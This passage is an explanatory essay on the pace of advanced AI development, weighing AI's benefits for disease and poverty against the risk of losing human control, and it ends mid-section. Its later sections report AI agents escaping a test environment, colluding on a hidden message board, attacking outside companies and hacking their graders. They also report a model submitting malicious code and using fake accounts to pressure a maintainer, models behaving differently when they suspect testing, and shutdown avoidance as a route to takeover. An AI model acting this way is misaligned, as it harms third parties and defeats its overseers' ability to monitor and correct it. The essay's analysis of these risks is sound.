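# How fast to develop advanced AI: its benefits weighed against the risk of losing human control

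## The question and its terms

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds top human experts in most intellectual work. How fast companies and governments should develop it is an open question. Such systems could reduce disease and poverty, so each year of delay could leave more people sick or poor. They could also escape human control, and that danger may grow when their capabilities improve faster than developers learn to make them safe.

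Suppose that advanced AI would produce a cure for a fatal disease in 2031, and that a slower schedule delays the cure until 2032. The patients who die of the disease during that year would have lived on the faster schedule. Suppose also that researchers spend the extra year examining the AI system and find that it has learned to deceive its testers, a fault they would otherwise have missed. The delay may then have saved a great many other people. In practice, nobody knows beforehand how many patients will die during the delay or whether the researchers will find anything.

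Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. He also argues there that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to improve safety.

### Basic terms

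Advanced AI, as defined above, includes systems far beyond any human expert, which many writers call superintelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for the question of pace.

The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time, including those that nobody outside the companies building them has used yet. The word also refers to those companies. Compute is the computing power used to train, study and run AI systems. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and software agents, has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the training process strengthens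 the behaviour that earned good scores.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. It is separate from capability, since a system can be very good at achieving goals that nobody intended.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. It is also commonly called recursive self-improvement, but Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve that term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. The automation Anthropic reported in its own work fell short of that. In May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, but people still decided which problems were worth working on.

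Loss of control is a lasting state in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct the AI systems that shape their future. It might happen suddenly, or gradually as people hand over one decision after another. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked outside companies. Many people took this failure of control as a warning, but it was not a loss of control in the sense used here, because it did not leave anyone permanently unable to stop the systems involved.

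### Ban, halt, pacing and preparation

People use "slow down", "pause" and "stop" loosely, and some of the quarrelling comes from that. At least four policies hide behind these words.

A permanent ban would forbid AI beyond some level of capability, with no plan to lift it. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on this subject in a personal capacity, considers the proposal to shut down nearly all AI development indefinitely to be close to this extreme. He thinks its advocates tend to skip a hard problem, which is that much alignment research needs capable AI systems to work on, so the shutdown may also stop the work meant to make AI safe.

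A halt stops the development of more capable systems for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. It therefore has to be spelled out in more detail than a ban. Favaro and Clark say a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A halt may also create an overhang, in which chips, data or methods accumulate and allow a sudden jump in capabilities when the halt ends. Halts and bans can overlap. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) says one form of slowing is to halt some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety, and she adds that this might mean a permanent end to systems that turn out to be intrinsically unsafe.

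Pacing limits how fast frontier capabilities grow while development continues. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, then said that the world needed to slow down. These statements are consistent if pacing is different from a halt. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing a little differently, as moderating when AI above a specified capability level arrives within a given jurisdiction. Under their definition, a pacing rule could include something very like a halt, stopping development at one capability level while allowing it to continue below that level.

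The fourth policy, preparation, is to build the means to slow down without yet using them. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". It would include ways for companies and governments to check one another's compliance, and agreed rules for when to act. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked for preparation in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, accurately described their request as one for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary".

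People who want the ability to slow AI development may still disagree about when to use it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, collects comments from people who signed the letter. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favour of stopping. Another, Micah Carroll, thought that countries might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban.

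### Slowing research, training or release

A second ambiguity concerns the stage of work that a rule would slow.

Limits on research act earliest. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies move compute away from research that makes models more capable and towards serving customers and safety work. In their worked example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. It is difficult to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to get around it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They reject the simplest rule,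 which would count everything an AI company does, partly because companies could then not shift their remaining compute to safety.

Limits on training apply to the models themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A company could presumably respect such a limit and still use that stage to make its models much better at code or science. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training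 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judge that even a crude freeze on this measure for a few months would do some good, though less than other kinds of pacing. They also expect that developers could game it.

Holding back a release keeps a system away from the public, and from criminals, but it may do little to slow development. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, observe that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before the public gets them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed on 7 April that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In March, Anthropic had already polled 130 of its research staff about working with the model. The median respondent estimated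 that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have with no AI, though Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat smaller. Even so, a model that outsiders could not use was already helping to build the next ones. Fist and Khan also worry that if progress speeds up, the gap between what the companies have and what everyone else has could become a large imbalance of power.

### Why "for or against AI" misdescribes the dispute

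Most people who want slower progress also want what AI could bring. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that most people underestimate both how radical the benefits of AI could be and how bad the risks could be. He argued for attending to the risks because they stood in the way of the benefits. The OpenAI employee who opposed stopping, but signed anyway, told his "accelerationist followers", people who want AI as fast as possible, that he shared their goal of eliminating death and disease.

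Many opponents of slowing AI development accept that the risk is real. The objections that Grace gathered in 2022 came largely from people who already feared that AI might kill everyone. Some thought a slowdown would hold back careful developers and let reckless ones win. Others thought worldwide coordination was hopeless, or that delay would only mean dying a few years later. Another argument was that safety research works best shortly before dangerous systems exist, which would make early delay close to worthless. Someone can hold any of these views and still think disaster is very likely.

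Carlsmith's position on restraint is mixed. He wants serious effort to make restraint possible, and he thinks a wiser civilisation would use quite a lot of it. But he grants that the forms of restraint actually available could do more harm than good, for instance by concentrating power, even if misaligned AI remains a significant risk.

Some people reject the terms on which both sides argue. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world. They think utopian and dystopian forecasts both make the mistake of treating AI as something like a separate species. Someone who agrees with them has little reason to ask how long to wait before building superintelligence.

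### The course of the debate

In December 2022 Grace complained that people worried about extinction from AI mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. An open letter in 2023 publicly proposed a pause, which Amodei, looking back, thinks made little sense at the time. In 2026 such calls began to come from inside the industry. Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped, and the employees' statement followed a week later. By early September Pachocki was saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Amodei published his first essay on pacing the same month. The White House took a different view. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI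 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of a meeting there with technology leaders on 29 September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By early December senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic were comparing measurements that a limit might be based on.

### What the answer turns on

How much delay is worth accepting depends on five questions, and people who agree on four of them can still end up far apart.

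One question is how large the benefits are and how soon they would arrive. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would do patients great harm. The harm is smaller if something other than AI sets the pace of medicine. Favaro and Clark point out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and where slow trials are the bottleneck, a year without better AI may set patients back by less than a year.

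Estimates of the risk differ even more. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism of the employees' statement thezvi reprints, describes experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance of AI destroying civilisation and those who see a chance above 90%. These figures are judgements, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate them.

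The decision also depends on a third quantity, how fast the risk falls with time. A 5% risk that a year of work would halve might give a strong reason to wait that year, while a 50% risk that the work would leave unchanged gives none, at least if the wait does nothing else of value. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of dice with fixed odds, because he thinks the odds depend on what developers and governments do. They also depend on when the extra time comes. He objected to the 2023 proposal because the models of that period were too weak to show the faults researchers now need to study. Waiting has its own dangers, such as war or pandemics, so the calculation has to separate state risk, which builds up with time spent in a situation, from step risk, which comes with moving to the next one.

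Whose interests count is an ethical question that better forecasts will not answer. Grace remarks that reaching a much better world slightly later is fine for posterity, but that people alive now could die just before it arrives. Those deaths weigh heavily against delay on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-run future, including on people not yet born, are a chief moral priority. Longtermists give far more weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and may accept a long wait to reduce it slightly.

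Finally, it matters whether rivals would slow down too. A company that stops alone may only change who is in front. Favaro and Clark think more time would probably be good for the world, but they warn that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but the systems for verifying such a slowdown did not exist at the time.

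## What advanced AI could do for disease and poverty, and what delay would cost

The case for developing AI quickly rests on three claims: advanced AI would make discoveries far faster than people do now, those discoveries would reach patients and poor households, and slowing frontier AI development would delay both. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true. Researchers might invent a drug that poor countries cannot afford to distribute, and a one-year slowdown in frontier development might delay treatments by only three months, or not at all.

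### How AI might speed up biology

*Machines of Loving Grace* gives a detailed version of the optimistic forecast. Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience before AI, imagines a "virtual biologist" that picks the experiments, directs lab robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that the AI would only analyse data that scientists have already collected. Millions of copies of the virtual biologist would run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

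Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks the supply of talented people limits them, because a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people several times, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but about 25 years passed before anyone realised that it could edit genes in general. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. He guesses that AI could make them at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because cells grow at their own speed and some experiments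 have to wait for the results of others.

On this forecast, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and cure most mental illness. It could prevent Alzheimer's disease, though perhaps not repair the damage in people who already have it. Amodei says he did not use a rigorous method to make the list.

In 2024, Amodei forecast these results 5 to 10 years after the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. In September 2026 he again forecast 5 to 10 years, this time counting from the present. Both forecasts point to roughly 2031 to 2036 if the first is counted from 2026.

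The inference from past discoveries is open to doubt. A list of breakthroughs that, in hindsight, somebody could have made sooner leaves out the connections that looked just as promising but came to nothing after years of testing. If there are many of those, a virtual biologist would produce far more promising ideas, but laboratories would still spend most of their time finding out which ones were wrong.

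### What has happened so far

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk.

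The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, and Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work. The finding about bottlenecks seems more trustworthy than the one about hours, since Google has little to gain from reporting that AI's ideas are piling up untested.

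Results are much easier to check in some fields than in others. A computer can verify a mathematical proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and try it in a living system to find out whether it works. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates for this reason. Robots help only a little so far. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated virtual labs, told Hall that automated physical labs can mostly run only some kinds of chemistry experiment, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

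Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions and models how far AI could raise scientific output. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and statistics if AI did every part of a research project except the physical work. In biology, chemistry and materials science it would rise only three to four times, because researchers there spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks. That is similar to the result of a rough calculation, in which someone who hands over everything except that 40% can finish 2.5 times as many projects in the same hours.

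Three to four is well below Amodei's ten, but the two figures measure different things, so the model does not refute him. The model counts output and does not fully account for the quality of hypotheses, while his argument is about a few exceptional ideas that make everything after them easier. So far, scientists seldom use AI to look for such ideas. Generating hypotheses made up 4.2% of the scientific sessions in Claude, although the scientists interviewed for the study considered it the most important activity for new discoveries.

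In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of the academics who answered their survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and more than half of the average user's scientific messages concerned reading and writing. Faster reading and writing can help a career without adding much to knowledge. NPR (2026) reported in February that AI was helping individual researchers advance but not necessarily benefiting science as a whole.

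### From discovery to patient

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, found it with the help of generative AI. On 9 September 2026, the company announced that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial on which approval usually depends (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The company calls it the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a Chinese market note on the announcement, the company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare the drug with a placebo over 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast patients lose lung capacity.

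Rentosertib is only one drug, and its decisive trial has barely begun, so it is not enough evidence to tell whether AI finds better medicines. Its development does show that the last stage takes a long time even after a drug has been discovered. A more capable AI might have found rentosertib sooner, but it could not have shortened the 52 weeks the trial requires.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. This is statistically sound, since a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients, other things equal. He points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks a drug that works very well could realistically go from start to finish in about a year. But COVID-19 was a favourable case, because infections spread fast and researchers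 could count them within months. Lung scarring and dementia develop slowly, so even an excellent drug against them would take time to show a benefit. Amodei accepts this for ageing, which happens over decades, and hopes for better animal and cell models, or simulations, that would reduce the need for repeated human trials.

Amodei's own figures show how much depends on faster approval. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives 7 to 8 years as the typical time for a drug candidate to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline. At that speed, a cure must enter the pipeline by 2028 or 2029 to reach patients by 2036. To meet that date, either most of the discoveries must come in the next two or three years or regulators must move much faster. Amodei wants regulators to prepare to move faster. They could, for example, accept computer predictions of toxicity in place of some animal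 tests, or early biological signs of benefit in place of long-term results. Without such reforms, he warns, AI "will simply jam or overload this system". *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that better software might also find suitable patients for trials more quickly.

### Poverty

Amodei is less confident about what AI can do for poverty than for disease, because he thinks economies depend on laws, habits and governments, which intelligence alone does not change. In 2024 he put GDP per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and said it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the United States but did little for sub-Saharan Africa.

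The health route looks the most promising to him, partly because some inventions are easier to deliver than others. People catch malaria repeatedly and need treatment each time, which takes organisation that poor countries often lack. A vaccine that worked after one dose would need much less of it. Releasing mosquitoes with a gene that wipes out their population would take only one or a few centralised actions. He guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

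AI could also make expertise cheap. A nurse in a clinic without a doctor could describe a case to a model and get a second opinion. A farmer could photograph a diseased leaf to find out what is wrong with it, and a child in a class of eighty could have a private tutor. Such help requires a charged phone, a signal and a model that works well in the local language. It also depends on other resources, since a correct diagnosis does little for a patient if the clinic has run out of the drug.

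Faster economic growth would matter most, if it happened. Amodei's "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from $2,000, growth of 20% gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, before allowing for a growing population. China's figure was around $13,000 when he wrote, so reaching it would take the full ten years or more. At 10%, the rate several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century, ten years gives about $5,200.

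Today's poorest countries may not be able to repeat East Asia's growth. East Asian countries grew by exporting, largely goods made with cheap labour, and automation could take that work away before poorer countries get it. Amodei mentions this problem but leaves it to economists and policymakers. It seems more serious than that suggests, because half of his 20% growth figure depends on repeating East Asia's success. He also describes corruption and poverty as feeding each other, and an AI adviser cannot do much to help a finance ministry that does not want honest advice.

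Who owns the gains also matters. In the policy essay, Amodei worries about an economy stuck on "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", and suggests that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for long-term income support. That might work in the United States, but a poor country with no frontier company to tax would depend on the generosity of others, or on competition making AI cheap. Mobile phones spread quickly across sub-Saharan Africa in the second way, through ordinary markets.

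### Which benefits a slower frontier would delay

A limit on new, more capable systems does not stop anyone from using existing ones. The Anthropic study roughly estimates that widespread adoption of today's AI could multiply scientific output by 1.41 in chemistry and by about two in computing and statistics. The larger multiples, three to four in the laboratory and 15 to 16 at the computer, need AI that can do all the intellectual work. On these estimates, a limit would delay only the gains beyond what today's AI can provide.

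Much of what AI could do for poor households need not wait for more advanced models. Nurses, farmers and pupils need electricity, an internet connection and a working health service or school more than they need a more capable model. Pacing AI development could even help them a little if, as Larsen and Dean propose, it moved compute from capabilities research to serving customers. But frontier research also tends to make existing abilities cheaper and more reliable, so slowing it might make poor clinics wait longer for a good AI medical adviser.

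Alzheimer's disease is different because nobody knows how to cure it. Slowing frontier AI development could therefore lead to more deaths, unless a safer kind of AI could help find a cure. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks safer AI would often be enough. Carlsmith summarises Aguirre's 2025 proposal as giving up AI systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and building "tool AI" instead. The best example of such a tool is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program whose creators won a Nobel Prize. It predicts the shapes of proteins very well but cannot plan, deceive or resist being switched off. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialised models across the sciences, and the scientists in their survey used such models about as much as coding assistants.

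Carlsmith agrees that there may be many ways to build narrower or less autonomous systems, and that in principle they could bring many of the same benefits. But he guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than supporters of strategies like Aguirre's tend to hope, and he thinks advocates of restraint should not play them down.

The virtual biologist in Amodei's forecast works alone for days, moves between subjects and outperforms the best human scientists. Aguirre would give up AI that combines these three abilities. People would still have AlphaFold and its successors, but they would have to choose the questions, run the projects and connect the results themselves. Current practice also suggests that specialised tools do not replace general ones. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use language models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions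 in their own field, with little overlap.

How much would be lost this way depends on what holds medicine back. If it is a shortage of brilliant ideas, as Amodei believes, then relying on tool AI gives up most of the benefit. If it is experiments and trials, the loss is smaller, because the virtual biologist would have to wait for them too. The evidence from 2026 fits the second explanation better, though it comes from people using AI much weaker than the systems Amodei describes. Many systems could also fall between tool AI and the virtual biologist. Google DeepMind describes agents that already search the literature, query databases and arrange analyses in minutes rather than hours or days. They are general and act partly on their own, but are not yet fully reliable. A workable version of Aguirre's rule would have to set a limit on how capable such agents may become.

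### What a year's delay could cost

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the 8 billion alive, according to the figures Carlsmith uses. Delaying advanced AI by a year would lead to that many additional deaths only if the technology would prevent every death and if a year's delay in developing it meant that patients benefited a year later.

In a simple model, treatments developed with advanced AI begin to reach people some time after the AI arrives. They then spread at a steady rate for ten years, until they prevent a fixed share of the deaths that would otherwise happen each year. If AI arrives a year later, all of this moves back by a year. The extra deaths up to any date equal 60 million annual deaths, times that share, times the average fraction of the rollout that would have been completed on the original schedule during the year before that date.

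If the lag is eight years, close to the present regulatory timetable, the rollout would on average have been 15% complete in the tenth year after AI was first due. With a share of 30%, the lives lost to the delay by the end of that year are 60 million × 0.30 × 0.15, or 2.7 million. If the lag is one year, roughly what Amodei hopes for, the rollout would have been 85% complete and the loss is 15.3 million lives.

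| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Extra deaths within ten years, one-year lag | Extra deaths within ten years, eight-year lag | Extra deaths in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.1 million | 0.9 million | 6 million |
| 30% | 15.3 million | 2.7 million | 18 million |
| 50% | 25.5 million | 4.5 million | 30 million |

The approval lag greatly changes how many people miss out in the first ten years, but not the long-run total, because with slow approval the same number miss out later. A long lag also gives ordinary medicine more time to find some of the cures without advanced AI, and if it does, fewer people miss out than the last column shows.

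Amodei's forecast, which includes doubling the human lifespan, would put the share above any in the table. Other considerations lower the figures. If trials are so congested that a year's delay in frontier AI delays treatments by only three months, every number falls by three quarters, and the 18 million in the middle row becomes 4.5 million. If existing models and narrower tools could deliver a third of the benefit in the meantime, that figure falls to 3 million. These losses are still very large, but some deaths take away many more years of life than others. A child saved from malaria may live another sixty years, while a man of 90 saved from cancer may die of something else within two. For that reason, Nick Bostrom counts expected quality-adjusted years of life rather than deaths in his 2026 model, which he uses to weigh such losses against the danger from AI itself.

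How much income a poor country would lose from a delay depends on how much AI would raise its growth. Suppose its economy grows by 4% a year without advanced AI and by 20% with it. If the change comes a year late, income will be about 13% lower than it would have been without the delay, for as long as the fast growth lasts. If AI raises growth only from 4% to 6%, the same delay leaves income about 2% lower.

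## How people could lose control of AI, and why speed matters

Those losses have to be weighed against the chance that people lose control of AI. That could happen through a takeover by misaligned AI systems, or through gradual disempowerment, in which no AI system rebels. Slower development would do more to prevent a takeover than to prevent gradual disempowerment.

### Takeover and gradual disempowerment

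In a takeover, misaligned AI systems act to keep people from interfering with them, and people never regain control. Suppose that a company's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, seize the servers they run on and lock out the engineers. If the engineers get back in a week later, this is a serious incident but not a takeover. It becomes a takeover if the agents spread to machines that nobody can find or switch off, and go on to run the power plants and factories that people depend on. Even without hating anyone, a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal afterwards. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

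In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of AI even if every system does what its owner asks. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people and so stop answering to them. The change becomes a loss of control when people can no longer reverse it.

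If AI replaces most workers, a government that raised half its revenue from taxes on wages might come to rely on a handful of AI companies for that money. A general strike would then do the government little harm, and automated police would not refuse orders. Ministers might begin to write laws that favor the companies funding the government. If voters can still vote the ministers out, people have lost influence but not control. They lose control if the government stops holding fair elections and nobody can make it resume, or if elections continue but the winners can no longer change what the automated ministries and companies do.

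The argument depends on whether people keep their formal rights once they lose their economic leverage. Norway earns a great deal from oil and gas and still answers to its voters, so a government that does not depend on taxing its citizens' wages can stay democratic. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs teachers, nurses and soldiers, while no country has yet tried to do without nearly all its workers.

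### How AI agents behaved in 2026

In the incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, the company was testing AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 700 of them found a way to communicate and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, investigated with help from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

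*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the incident and draws on METR's work, gives data on 1,206 agents. In at least twenty transcripts, an agent considered whether to join the attack or other cheating. In three transcripts, an agent raised the possibility of warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to. The agents also tried to break into the software that graded their work, which suggests that their main goal was a high score.

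Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a more capable swarm that is no better aligned than this one. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is his guess about future capabilities, and OpenAI's agents did nothing on that scale.

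Also in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

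Such behaviour might be excused if the model thought the target was part of the exercise. This is plausible for four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The excuse is less plausible for Mythos 5. When the institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

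Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, which might mean alignment is improving. But they also wrote more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop. If awareness explains it, the results are weak evidence of what the models would do when they believe nobody is watching.

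None of this is evidence that present systems could take over. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

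If the risk is low because the models are weak, it may rise as they improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models are scaled up. How long an assessment of low risk stays valid therefore depends on how fast capabilities are growing.

### METR's measurement of the speed-up

That growth has probably accelerated. The main estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing some fifteen Anthropic employees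 and studying internal data on test results, training compute, staffing and AI use.

The published part of the case is based on a score that combines many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR analysed the benchmarks in other ways and got figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the benchmarks understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look faster than it was.

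METR also used evidence it could not publish. Most of its team settled on a doubling but would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. They are confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the change, and they guess that AI now accounts for about 80% of it. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's staff have no consensus on how much of the change is due to AI.

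Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions targeted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable worry for anyone who wants slower progress. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking much of the reasoning. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it depends on AI companies for access and admits that criticising redactions could reduce that access. The public evidence supports some acceleration fairly well, but accepting the 80% figure mostly means trusting METR's judgement.

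Anthropic publicly gave a lower figure, saying in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Using numbers from the private version of that report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

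The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to set a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress crosses that threshold when AI drives it to twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

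### How speed could weaken control

**Faster development leaves less time to study each model.** Suppose researchers need six months to work out why a model deceives its testers and to correct the fault. If a much more capable model arrives every year, they can apply what they learned to the next one. If one arrives every six months, they finish just as the next model appears, and the fault may have taken a new form.

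AI can also speed up the study of models, so faster progress need not mean less research per model. But some of the work still takes calendar time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like the ones described above and found three. Weeks later, it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed, and then widened the search to about 481 million. Slower progress would directly help with this problem if researchers used the time well.

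**Automated AI research.** If AI does more of the research, the next model arrives sooner and people have less time to examine the current one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must already be speeding up research. She works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic.

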